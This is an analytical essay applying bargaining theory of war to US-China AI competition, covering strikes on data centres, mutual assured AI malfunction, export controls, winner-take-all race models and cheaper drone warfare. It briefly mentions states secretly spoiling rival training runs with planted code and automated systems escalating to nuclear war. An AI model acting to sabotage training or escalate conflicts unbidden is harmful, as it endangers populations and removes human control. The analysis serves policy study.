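Data centres have already become targets. On 1 March 2026, during the renewed fighting, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. Iranian state media said the one in Bahrain was a target because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Brookings notes that data centres are costly to conceal and often easy to damage. The United States and China have most of their data centres at home, however, which should protect them from all but the most aggressive attacks, according to Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*.

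*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* finds, from a model of attacks on both countries' computing power, that even extensive attacks would delay AI development by roughly one to five years. A government could offset much of the loss by taking over the surviving chips.

In the example, stopping A's programme for good was worth 3 to B. Delaying the same shift in power by one year is worth only 0.27, and delaying it by five years is worth 1.14. If B loses 0.6 by attacking, the attack has to delay the shift by about 2.3 years to be worthwhile. A short delay could be worth more to a state that is only slightly behind. China's models trail American ones by only months, so a one-year halt to American progress could put China ahead if its own work continued.

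Skilled people are harder to replace than buildings, and Delaney lists frequent assassinations of AI researchers as a possible form of attack. But researchers publish, change jobs and train others, and AI is taking over some of their work.

Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, differ most from anything in a nuclear programme because a state can copy them, which it cannot do with a centrifuge. Once a model is finished, its owner can store copies of the weights at a hidden site elsewhere in the country, and bombing the building where the model was trained would not destroy them. An attacker would therefore have to strike before training ended or destroy much more of the rival's computing power, since the rival would still need chips to run the copies.

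### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the threat of attack could keep the peace. In their view, great powers will sabotage a rival's AI project if it seems likely to give the rival sole control of superintelligence, or if the rival might lose control of it. Expecting sabotage, states would not attempt such a project. The paper calls this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. The sabotage could range from secretly spoiling a training run to destroying data centres. The three say they are describing a form of deterrence that may soon exist, not advocating attacks.

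*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also says that this could become the default if sabotage is easy enough, and that AI progress would then stall even if states made no agreement. In Debs and Monteiro's terms, MAIM treats a bid for superintelligence as a visible investment that the threat of attack deters.

Delaney breaks the argument into three claims, taking the United States as the leader. He puts the chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless at about 70 per cent. If China does expect this, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack. If that happens, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three claims hold. He notes that the claims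 affect each other, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate.

Many of the objections concern whether the threat would be credible. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney replies that computing power is still very concentrated and fairly easy to sabotage. A Modern War Institute scenario likewise has an economy that depends on a few dozen giant sites. The two counts are compatible, since interrupting the largest training runs would require hitting far fewer targets than ending a country's AI programme. China could damage electronics across the United States with one or a few high-altitude nuclear explosions, but it would have to start a nuclear war to avert a danger that was still only a forecast.

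Cyberattacks are easier to threaten because states already make them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), doubt that such attacks would work against a well-funded, state-backed project, which might use many AIs to find and fix its own bugs. If they are right, the most advanced projects would be the hardest to stop. An attacker might do better by planting malicious code in a training run, or merely claiming to have done so. Delaney suggests the owner might then be afraid to use the model for sensitive military work.

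There is also no obvious point at which to attack. The leader could add chips and lengthen training runs a little at a time, so that no single step seemed worth a war. Delaney answers that unclear limits can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country would ever do so. An attacker could also start with minor sabotage to show that it was serious. The comparison with aircraft is imperfect, because NATO can respond to the next incursion, while a state that waits too long to stop a superintelligence may not get another chance.

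Poor intelligence makes the problem worse. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) criticised MAIM soon after MAIM was published, and Mazarr quotes its warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Each side would study the other's progress with growing suspicion, without knowing when the decisive moment had come. Mazarr adds that the analogy with nuclear deterrence is backwards, because mutual assured destruction worked by ensuring that neither side could gain by striking first, while MAIM depends on each side being able to do so.

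How one judges the arrangement may depend on its possible effects on AI itself. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a series of games and finds that cumulative risks, such as misuse and proliferation, could create conditions for cooperation. Delaney thinks that if superintelligence is nearly impossible to make safe without a long pause, sabotage severe enough to force a slowdown could be worth some risk of war. Someone who expects nuclear war to be much worse, or AI safety to be easier, would find that risk harder to justify.

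### Why a monopoly may be more dangerous than a race

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) also examine when a government would be tempted to attack. They argue that this depends on four variables: the kind of power shift it expects, how well an attack would work, how much it would lose by attacking, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. The AI research newsletter Import AI quotes their finding that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first.

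Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios and judge the absolute probability of preventive war to be low. They think a state would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

Under the bargaining model, a state may have more reason to attack to preserve its own AGI monopoly than to prevent a rival's. The monopolist is the declining state, because its advantage will shrink when its rival catches up. It already has AGI and knows more about what the technology can do, so it is less likely to dismiss the coming loss as speculation. It may also have better weapons and intelligence, which would make an attack more effective and reduce its own losses. A state that wants to prevent a monopoly has to act earlier, on a forecast, and possibly against a stronger opponent.

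The closest historical case is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. It ended peacefully, perhaps partly because the Americans expected it to last longer. An AI monopolist with better information about when its rival would catch up might feel more pressure to attack.

Current beliefs in China give little reason to fear an early attack. Mazarr says that most reports on official thinking there describe a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that preventive conflict should be unlikely if policymakers recognise that decisive victories would remain hard to win even with AGI. Both arguments depend on what leaders believe. Import AI points out that warning governments about how powerful AI could become may help them prepare, but may also give them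 a reason to attack.

### Three ways to make an attack less attractive

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller divides the ways to avert an attack into denial, punishment and positive inducements. Denial means making the attack less likely to succeed, for example by strengthening or hiding AI facilities. Punishment means threatening retaliation. Inducements, such as sharing technology, make peace more valuable to the potential attacker.

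In the secret-programme example, B was willing to attack once it was 20 per cent sure that A had a programme. Each method can raise that threshold to 40 per cent. Stronger defences do this if they halve the chance that an attack will work, a threat of retaliation if it doubles B's cost from 0.6 to 1.2, and an offer to share the technology if it halves B's loss.

Punishment works less well if the victim can't identify the attacker. The source of a missile strike would be obvious, but the source of a cyberattack, an assassination or a fire at a power station might not be. If B thinks A has only a 50 per cent chance of tracing the attack, the same threat adds 0.3 to B's expected cost, and the threshold falls from 40 to 30 per cent.

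In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) favour making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. Mazarr recommends a similar policy and better intelligence. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how a leading state might reassure its rivals. Supporters of MAIM, by contrast, have reason to want AI projects to be vulnerable. Delaney notes that they might prefer data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and security weak enough for rivals to see inside each other's projects.

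Mazarr would defend, disperse and hide parts of the AI industry. Hiding them would make an attack less effective, but Debs and Monteiro's theory suggests it would also make a secret programme harder for a rival to rule out. Backup sites that the rival knows about but can't easily destroy would discourage an attack while raising less suspicion.

### The proposal to plan for strikes on Chinese data centres

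In August 2026 the possibility of attacking China's AI programme entered the Washington policy debate. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is imminent or already exists. It recommends rehearsing when and how Washington might intervene to prevent a Chinese AGI. It also advises the government to track progress towards AGI, discuss AGI with China, and prepare to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first. Theft could be a substitute for war, since a state that can copy a rival's model has less to fear from letting the rival finish it.

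Stokes discusses violent options in more detail in the body of the report. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes passages saying that a state that had fallen behind could sabotage the leader's systems by infiltration or cyberattack, that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and that data centres "can be bombed with conventional munitions". Stokes also acknowledges that bombing would cross a major threshold in relations between the two countries. At an online event on 3 September, he said that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start to assess what intelligence they would need to justify such action. He was calling for planning, which is less than the headlines implied, but that may not reassure a rival.

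Chinese media reacted angrily. A commentary in 中华网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* said the report used a hypothetical technology to justify attacking civilian infrastructure. The phrase "extremely reckless" in the headline came from the American arms analyst William Hartung, who warned of a war between two nuclear powers. The commentary conceded that a think tank does not decide American policy, but said that such public discussion poisons the atmosphere. A Shanghai AI researcher attributed the talk of strikes to American anxiety, according to 看看新闻's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026). The Chinese government may see the matter differently.

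### Export controls and sabotage as substitutes for war

A state that fears a rival's progress can try to slow it without going to war. Peter Schram (2021) calls this "hassling". As Liu and Wen explain, Schram shows that a declining state can solve the commitment problem by starting a low-level conflict that slows the shift in power. Export controls on AI chips or covert sabotage could work the same way.

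Suppose B's chance of winning is about to fall from 0.60 to 0.48 in one year, A makes the offers, and war would destroy a tenth of the stake. Fighting now is worth 5.94 to B, while peace is worth at most 5.32, so B attacks. Now suppose B can use export controls to spread the same fall over three years, at a cost of 5 per cent of the stake in each of those years. Peace is then worth up to 5.99 to B, so the two can make a deal. The controls waste about 0.14 in total, an eighth of what a war would destroy. A also does better than in a war, getting about 4.9 instead of 4.0.

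The controls have to slow A substantially, and they may stop doing so if A smuggles chips, designs its own or finds ways to need fewer. Sabotage can also lose its effect, because a victim that discovers the sabotage can repair the flaws it exploited. Sabotage carries a greater risk of escalation than the controls, because the victim may retaliate or mistake a limited operation for the start of a larger attack.

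American chip controls fit the example if the United States is the declining state and is trying to slow a China that is catching up. But if a fast takeoff in American laboratories would widen the American lead, China is the declining state, and the controls speed its decline. In the example, a declining state has a reason to attack if it loses more than about 0.05 a year, so controls that raised China's yearly loss from 0.04 to 0.06 would give it one.

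## Indivisible stakes and winner-take-all races

Many people describe the competition over advanced AI as a race with a single winner. If they are right, two competing governments may seem to have nothing to bargain over, because there is no outcome between winning and losing.

A stake can be indivisible because it cannot be physically split, like a throne, or because people refuse to split it, as they may with a holy city. It can also be indivisible because it gives the winner power over everything else. Two states might agree on how to divide chips, markets and territory, but whichever state gained that power could later change the division. Superintelligence would be such a stake if it brought a decisive strategic advantage.

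### Dividing the chance instead of the stake

Fearon supports his doubts about indivisible stakes with historical examples. Before the age of nationalism, European princes often bought, sold and partitioned land. In 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. Custom and domestic politics made the throne indivisible. Two candidates could in principle have reigned in alternate years, but this would have broken so many conventions that no government could have made it work at home.

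Powell goes further and argues that a deal exists even when a stake must go whole to one side, because the two states can divide the chance of getting it. In the original example, A would win a war with probability 0.6, and after costs of 0.10 and 0.15 war is worth 0.50 to A and 0.25 to B. If they draw lots instead, with a 60 per cent chance for A, the draw is worth 0.60 to A and 0.40 to B. Each state has the same chance of getting the stake as in a war but avoids the costs of fighting.

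Both sides prefer the draw to war if it gives A any chance of winning between 0.50 and 0.75, which is the same bargaining range as when they could split the stake. Even a leader who loves risk should prefer a draw at the odds of war, since it is the same gamble with less destruction. Powell shows that this holds for any method of settling a dispute, however complicated, that uses up resources, as long as both sides agree on the odds.

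Whoever loses the draw will fight, because the loser gets nothing by accepting the result, while war is worth 0.50 to A and 0.25 to B. Both sides can foresee this, so the draw does not settle the dispute. Powell compares the draw to arbitration. Two firms in a contract dispute would rather accept binding arbitration than pay for a trial, provided their chances are about the same in both. But if the loser can still go to court, the firms gain little from arbitration.

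Powell concludes that indivisibility is a commitment problem, which leaves two rationalist explanations of war instead of Fearon's three. Both sides would honor the draw if B would lose more than 0.25 by breaking it and A more than 0.50. They could also honor it if the stake made its owner stronger, as control of a mountain pass might but control of a shrine probably would not. If the stake raised A's chance of winning a war above 0.85, B would lose more by fighting than it could expect to gain.

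### When people refuse to divide

Other scholars give indivisibility a larger role. Ron Hassner, whose work Powell summarises, argues that people often see sacred places as inherently indivisible, and that disputed territory looks more indivisible the longer the dispute lasts. Stacie Goddard explains how this can happen in *Uncommon Ground* (2006), which discusses Jerusalem, Ireland, Kosovo and Kashmir. Leaders choose arguments for their claims to gain a political advantage, but the arguments that win over their supporters can leave the leaders unable to recognise any legitimacy in the other side's claim. Duck of Minerva's *Territoriality and Beyond* (2009) quotes a post in which she adds Taiwan to these cases and calls indivisible territory a social construct.

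Goddard (2010), in *Constructing Indivisibility*, objects that rational choice theories assume indivisibility away by reducing it to mechanisms within the bargaining process. Powell accepts that states may bargain harder over some issues, but argues that this does not explain war, because both sides would still do better by drawing lots than by fighting.

His reply assumes that people care only about who ends up with the stake. Believers might find it worse to gamble a shrine away than to lose it in battle. If each side would feel this extra loss after losing the draw, and the loss is greater than 0.25, the total cost of the war in the example, no odds are acceptable to both sides. Even a perfectly enforced draw would then fail, so the cause would not be a commitment problem. How often people feel this strongly is an empirical question.

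Monica Toft explains ethnic violence through indivisible territory and also points to time horizons, using Russia's two wars in Chechnya as an example. People who believe they are fighting for God, or for a nation that will last forever, may think the costs of a war are small compared with what they could win. If a war costs half of what the stake is worth in one year, it costs about 5 per cent of the stake's total value when the future is worth ten times as much as this year, but only 0.5 per cent when the future is worth 100 times as much. The bargaining range therefore becomes very narrow when people value the future this highly, but it does not disappear.

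*Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible* gives a more optimistic view of such disputes, drawing on evolutionary and cognitive research on religion. If Goddard is right that leaders' arguments help to make a stake indivisible, the same could happen with AI. A government that has told its public for years that the winner of the AI race will rule the world may find it hard to justify settling for a tie.

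### Could two states share AI supremacy?

Suppose the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Part of its prize would be wealth, such as new medicines and faster growth, which it could share by paying its rival or giving it a copy of the technology. Another part would be safety from attack, which both states can have at once.

The United States and China could not both have the power to dictate terms to each other, but neither has to have it. A monarchy needs someone on the throne, whereas the two countries can live, as they do now, without either being able to impose its will on the other.

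Leaders may also value being first for its own sake. Only one state can be first, but the winner could compensate the other. If being first were worth 0.3 of the prize, A could have that and another 0.3 in wealth and influence, leaving B with 0.4. With the original numbers, a deal exists as long as being first is worth no more than 0.75 of the prize, since A can then leave B the 0.25 it would expect from war.

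But A may not keep its promise. Suppose A promises B 0.40 before the breakthrough. Afterwards A would win a war with probability 0.95, at a cost of 0.10, so it would rather fight than leave B more than 0.15. B could expect 0.25 from fighting now, so it does better to attack unless A can give it enough in advance. The states could therefore share most of the benefits of supremacy if they could rely on promises, and the obstacle is the same commitment problem that a large power shift creates.

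### A joint project, a contract and a draw

In a joint project, the two states would build the system together and each keep a full copy. If this left A's chance of winning a war at 0.60, A would have no reason to fight to take back B's 0.40 share, because keeping its own 0.60 share would still be better than war. Each state would have to trust the other not to run a secret project or seize the shared computers before the work was finished. The copies might also give the states unequal power, because a state with more chips and factories could do more with its copy.

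In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe suggest a looser arrangement, in which a cartel of leading states and companies would enforce standards that make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Companies that joined could charge governments higher prices and avoid being shut out of profitable markets. Members would share the commercial benefits but still compete for military advantage.

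A benefit-sharing contract, often called a windfall clause, lets the race continue and promises the loser part of the proceeds. The promise is most credible if the winner gains only a commercial lead, because the loser would still be strong enough to insist on payment. If the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, the loser is least able to collect the money, even though that is when it needs the money most.

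The states could also draw lots for who goes first, with the loser stopping its own project until the winner has finished. Suppose A wins the draw. While A is building, B's chance of winning a war remains 0.4, so B can attack or secretly resume work. Once A has finished, B's chance may be too low to make an attack worthwhile, but B then has to accept whatever A gives it. B would therefore have to give up its chance to fight while that chance was still worth something.

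A series of smaller draws might be safer. If the states took turns building slightly better models, the state behind in one round could expect to lead in the next. This would fail if even a small lead let its holder stay ahead permanently. The joint project looks the most promising of the three because, if it worked, neither state would ever be at the other's mercy.

### When second place is worth something

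A race, like a war, is a costly way to decide who gets a prize. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that neglects safety. Coming first is worth W and coming second is worth L. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability x, less than a half. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c, representing dangers such as misuse or loss of control.

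A country that accelerates alone improves its chance of coming first by 0.5 − x. This is worth the cost if

(0.5 − x)(W − L) > c

Suppose first place is worth 10, x is 0.2 and c is 2. A country's payoffs are then:

| Its own pace | Rival's pace | Second place worth 1 | Second place worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 0.8 | 4.0 |
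| Accelerated | Accelerated | 3.5 | 5.5 |

If second place is worth 1, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. Both end up with 3.5 when they could have had 5.5 by both staying at the baseline pace, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If second place is worth 5, a country does better staying at the baseline pace as long as its rival does too. The incentive to accelerate changes when second place is worth about 3.3.

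Powell's argument about lotteries also applies here. Each country has an even chance of coming first whether both race or both hold back, so mutual restraint is like a lottery with the same odds as the race but without its drawbacks. When the race is a prisoner's dilemma, both countries would prefer mutual restraint, but neither can trust the other to keep to the baseline pace.

Sharing helps because it makes second place better and first place less attractive. If the winner had to give the loser 1.2, the two places would be worth 8.8 and 2.2, which is just enough to end the dilemma. However, both countries may still accelerate, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate will bear the cost c anyway and so gains by accelerating too. Sharing therefore makes restraint stable only if each country already trusts the other to hold back.

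Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, any of which may bring AGI. If one country accelerates, its rival may do the same from the next round on. Suppose that second place is worth 1 and that, until AGI arrives, each country earns 1 per round from AI if both hold back, 0.9 if both accelerate, and 1.1 if it accelerates alone. The threat of retaliation can then sustain restraint as long as each country can see what the other is doing and the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below about 73 per cent. Above that level, the race is too likely to end before retaliation matters.

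In Root's first game, economic growth is highest when the United States and China cooperate, but in equilibrium they sabotage each other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play or preemptive strikes makes the competition worse. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, repeated play can support restraint. Each side in a prisoner's dilemma has a defensive reason not to cooperate, the fear of being left behind, and an offensive one, the temptation to get ahead. A better second place would reduce the fear, but it would not remove the temptation unless coming first also became less valuable.

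### The "suicide region"

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, examines a later stage, when two states are ready to deploy AGI and each must decide whether to go first. Let V be the value of a safe AGI, π the chance that it is safe, D the damage each state suffers if it is not, and I the cost of deploying it. The state that goes first is the leader, and the other receives a share S of the value. Their payoffs are:

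Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected damage, (1 − π)D, is the same for both, so it makes no difference to a state choosing between leading and following. Each prefers to lead when

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π)

Suppose the AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, an unsafe one would do 200 in damage to each state, deployment costs the leader 8, and the follower gains nothing. Each state wants to go first if V is above 10, but the leader can expect to gain only if V is above 60. Tan calls the range between 10 and 60 the suicide region. If V is 30, the leader expects to lose 24 and the follower expects to lose 40. Each would rather lead than follow, although both would be better off if neither deployed the system.

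The prospect of a worse disaster doesn't deter the states. If D doubles to 400, each state still wants to go first once V is above 10, but the leader can now expect to gain only if V is above 110. Tan therefore expects that a limited AI accident would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. An accident could even speed up the race if each state trusted its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose a state thinks its own system is 80 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's only 70 per cent. With D at 200, it would deploy even a worthless system to stop its rival from going first.

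Giving the follower a small share changes little. With the original numbers, a share of 20 per cent raises the value at which states want to go first from 10 to about 17, whereas a share of 40 per cent raises it to 50. The suicide region disappears at about 45 per cent. At 50 per cent nobody wants to go first, because the leader would bear the burden of deployment and get no more than the follower.

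Tan assumes that if one state waits, the other will deploy. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, two countries that both hold back avoid the shared cost, so a large enough cost can make restraint stable. Tan replies that their model describes a choice made before the race begins, while the suicide region arises once the race is under way. But if one state's waiting would lead the other to wait too, the damage would no longer cancel out, and at a value of 30 neither would deploy.

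The proposed remedy also depends on the winner giving the loser its share. Tan sets that share close to zero in the basic model because the winner would dominate the loser militarily, economically and politically. A state that powerful could also withhold the share.

### If leaders only believe the race is winner-take-all

Governments act on their estimates of what second place would be worth, and those estimates may be wrong. Karl Mueller argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whatever the technology can do. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the risks and rewards alike, but their example can also show what happens if their views differ.

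Suppose one government thinks second place is worth 1 and the other thinks it is worth 5. The first accelerates whatever its rival does. The second would have preferred to hold back, but it accelerates too once it expects the first to do so. Both can also end up accelerating if both think second place is worth 5 but each suspects the other of thinking it is worth 1. A government that is unsure whether second place is worth 1 or 5 accelerates once it puts more than about 42 per cent probability on the lower value. A mistaken belief can also cause war if a state attacks to prevent dominance that its rival would never have gained.

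Fearon argues in the same volume that sudden "wonder weapons" and a shift in the global balance of power are too unlikely to justify intensive arms racing or preemptive attacks. If both governments accepted this, and each knew the other did, they would have less reason to race. A state can also make second place better without relying on the winner's promises. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy of resilience would do this, because it does not depend on the United States winning the race.

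The United States and China may already see the prize differently. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that the United States may be more focused on building the most advanced AI systems, and China on putting them to wide use. A country that expects to benefit from systems developed elsewhere has less to fear from coming second. But if American leaders think only first place counts and accelerate, China still has a reason in the model to do so too.

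## Cheaper fighting and the advantage of striking first

Secrets, overconfidence and shifts in power are more dangerous when two states would lose less by fighting, because they gain from settling by avoiding those losses. If AI reduces the losses from using force, it could make war more likely even if each side's chance of winning stays the same.

### What a narrow bargaining range does

In the original example, A would win with probability 0.6, war costs A 0.10 and B 0.15, and the bargaining range runs from 0.50 to 0.75. If AI cuts the costs to 0.02 and 0.03, the range runs only from 0.58 to 0.63. Its width equals the combined costs, so it shrinks from 0.25 to 0.05.

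Both sides still prefer a share of 0.60 to war, so cheaper fighting does not cause war by itself. Two states that agree about their strength and expect it to stay the same can settle within a narrow range. But a smaller disagreement about strength, or a smaller expected change in it, can now prevent a settlement.

| Change that can upset a deal | War costs 0.25 in total | War costs 0.05 in total |
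|---|---|---|
| Disagreement about A's chance of winning | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Rise in A's chance that makes a share of 0.60 worse for A than war | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Less destructive fighting also makes smaller power shifts dangerous. In the earlier example of preventive war, when B makes the offers and fighting would destroy a quarter of the stake every year, B attacks only if its chance of winning will fall by more than about 0.41 in a year. If fighting would destroy only a twentieth, a fall of 0.10 is enough. When A makes the offers, this threshold changes much less, from about 0.07 to 0.05.

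States are also more willing to risk war when it does them less damage. In the example of the hidden AI system, war did 0.1 of damage to each side, and A made the risky demand once it was more than 40 per cent sure that B was weak. If war does only 0.02 of damage to each side, A makes that demand once it is about 12 per cent sure. The chance of war just above the threshold rises from nearly 60 per cent to 88 per cent. The expected loss falls from 0.12 to about 0.035 because each war destroys less, but this calculation excludes harm to other countries and to anyone whose losses the leaders ignore.

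### The price of a strike and the cost of a war

Drones spare the lives of the attacker's forces. *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats* (Sterbenz and Trager, 2019) reports that the United States lost a tenth of its aerial personnel in Vietnam but no pilots in 568 drone strikes between 2002 and 2015. Drones can also save money. *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that Russia spends about $350,000 per target hit with Shahed-type drones, compared with about $1 million with its most cost-effective missile. In June 2026 the commander of Ukraine's drone forces put the cost of killing one Russian soldier at less than $1,000, according to RBC-Ukraine.

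Leaders may also face less opposition at home. CNAS's *Proliferated Drones* found a clear difference between Americans' willingness to use force with drones and with crewed aircraft, though its 259 respondents were not a representative sample. AFCEA's *Drone Use Influences Choice to Start or Escalate Conflicts* reports that almost 70 per cent of the people surveyed for the project would send drones into contested territory.

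AI has made some cyberattacks very cheap to attempt. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites British tests in which a full attempt at a simulated network attack cost about £65. The best model in early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best model 18 months earlier, but no public model finished the attack.

Sterbenz and Trager point out that cheaper weapons may not make war less costly, because the enemy may still be able to do great damage. In the model, a drone that saves A money also hurts B. Suppose only A has such drones, and they cut A's cost of war from 0.10 to 0.02 but raise B's from 0.15 to 0.25. The bargaining range moves in A's favour, to between 0.58 and 0.85, and becomes slightly wider. If both sides have drones, each saves on its own attacks but suffers more from the other's.

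Ukraine shows how large that damage can be, even when weapons are cheap. McCabe (2026) estimates in *Russian Blood and Treasure* that Russia has suffered about 1.4 million casualties, including as many as 450,000 deaths, while gaining little territory. Ukraine's Defence Ministry says that drones alone killed or wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers between January and late October 2026 (Rushton, 2026, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*). The ministry has an interest in reporting a high figure, but McCabe's independent estimate also implies enormous losses.

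The American campaign against Iran in 2026 was unusual in costing the attacker few lives but a great deal of money. CSIS's *The War May Be Ending. What Did Epic Fury Cost?* counts 13 American deaths and puts the cost to the government at about $40 billion, including $26.1 billion for munitions. Iranian missiles and drones did between $4 billion and $9.4 billion of damage to American bases, even though the United States and its partners intercepted up to 90 per cent of them. Moody's, a financial research company, put the cost to Americans at $132 billion. Unlike Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, China could do comparable damage to the American homeland.

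### Escalation and nuclear risk

A small risk of nuclear war can offset most of what AI saves on the battlefield. Suppose fighting costs each side 0.02, but there is a 5 per cent chance that it leads to a nuclear exchange in which each side loses twice the value of the stake. That risk adds 0.10 to each side's expected cost, bringing it to 0.12. The bargaining range is then 0.24 wide, almost as wide as before AI made fighting cheaper.

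AI could increase this risk. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. They worry that states might let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and doubt that every nuclear power will rule this out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that one side may mistake an error for a deliberate attack, and that automated systems and hurried officials could escalate a conflict that nobody had decided to start.

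The losses from a war widen the bargaining range only if leaders expect them. Leaders have more reason to settle if they know that a drone battle over an island could turn nuclear. Those who wrongly believe that it will stay limited underestimate their losses when they bargain, and learn of the mistake too late. AI is therefore most dangerous here if it reduces the visible losses from starting a fight while raising a risk of escalation that leaders overlook.

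### Do cheap threats prevent fights?

Cheaper fighting might also keep the peace by making threats easier to believe. States usually rely on costly signals, such as mobilisation, to convince a rival. During the Cold War, for example, the United States kept troops in Germany. They could not have stopped a Soviet invasion, but their deaths would have drawn the United States into the war. In *Deterrence in the Drone Age*, Zegart (2014) argues that such signals show that a state is willing to start fighting, but not that it will continue. A state with armed drones can credibly say "I can send drones at you, all day long, with no risk to me", and the target may then give way without a fight.

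Sterbenz and Trager treat a threat to fight as credible if the state's chance of winning, times the value of the stake, exceeds its cost of war. Suppose state A has a 0.8 chance of winning a stake worth 1 from state B. If a ground invasion would cost 0.9, A expects to lose 0.1 by fighting, so its threat is a bluff. If drones would give A the same chance of winning at a cost of 0.1, A expects to gain 0.7, and B has good reason to believe the threat.

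However, A can now also threaten B over smaller matters. Even if the stake were worth only 0.2, A would expect to gain 0.06 by fighting. Sterbenz and Trager accept that low costs make states more willing to contest issues. They also expect a state with cheap weapons to rely more on its reputation for carrying out threats, and sometimes to fight to protect that reputation.

Zegart later surveyed 259 foreign military officers and found that costly signals were less convincing than theorists had assumed. According to Stanford's summary, the research concerns advanced drones that were still in development, used by a state with armed drones against one without them. Zegart also expected the targets to develop countermeasures. The survey is evidence of what the officers found persuasive, but not of how governments behave under attack.

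Recent wars offer only a rough test. In January 2026 Donald Trump threatened to intervene if Iran continued its crackdown on protesters, and American forces began moving to the region. The threat did not prevent the war that began in February. Russia and Ukraine have attacked each other with drones for years, and neither has given way. But Iran, Russia and Ukraine all had armed drones, so these cases fall outside Zegart's main claim. They do suggest that the claim has little bearing on the United States and China, which both have such weapons too. Sterbenz and Trager reach the same conclusion for rivals that can badly hurt each other. Sending drones to the border requires little sacrifice, so it cannot show that a state would accept the far greater sacrifice of a war.

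A threat must also come with a believable promise to stop if the target complies. Grieco and Hutto find that armed drones make this promise hard to believe, according to the Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021). They studied terrorist groups, which drones can watch constantly and strike at little risk, so a group has little reason to think that complying will make it safe. States may find such promises easier to make, but the cheaper an attack is, the less a state loses by breaking its promise and attacking.

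### When peace costs more than war

War can also become attractive because peace is expensive. Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, notes that the standard bargaining model assumes that peace costs nothing, although states often spend heavily on deterring each other. Coe shows that this spending can cause war by itself only if peace costs more than war.

Suppose each state spends 5 per cent of the stake every year on weapons that it needs only because the other has them. Peace then leaves 90 per cent of the stake for them to divide. A war that destroyed a quarter of the stake would leave 75 per cent, so they would do better to stay at peace. If AI cut the destruction to 5 per cent, and the winner could then stop arming, war would leave 95 per cent. No division of the 90 per cent left by peace could give both sides as much as they expect from fighting.

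Coe explains the 2003 Iraq War in this way, as an American attempt to escape the continuing cost of containing Iraq. Debs and Monteiro instead stress the fear of a hidden weapons programme, but the two accounts are compatible because that fear helped make containment expensive. Coe also concludes that outsiders who prevent such a war by making it costlier may leave both sides worse off if peace remains as expensive as before.

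The two states would do better still if they both stopped arming. Coe attributes their failure to agree on this to private information and promises that neither side can trust. Powell made a similar point about the cost of deterrence, but Coe adds that governments choose between war and other wasteful responses to these problems, and fight only when war is less wasteful than the alternatives.

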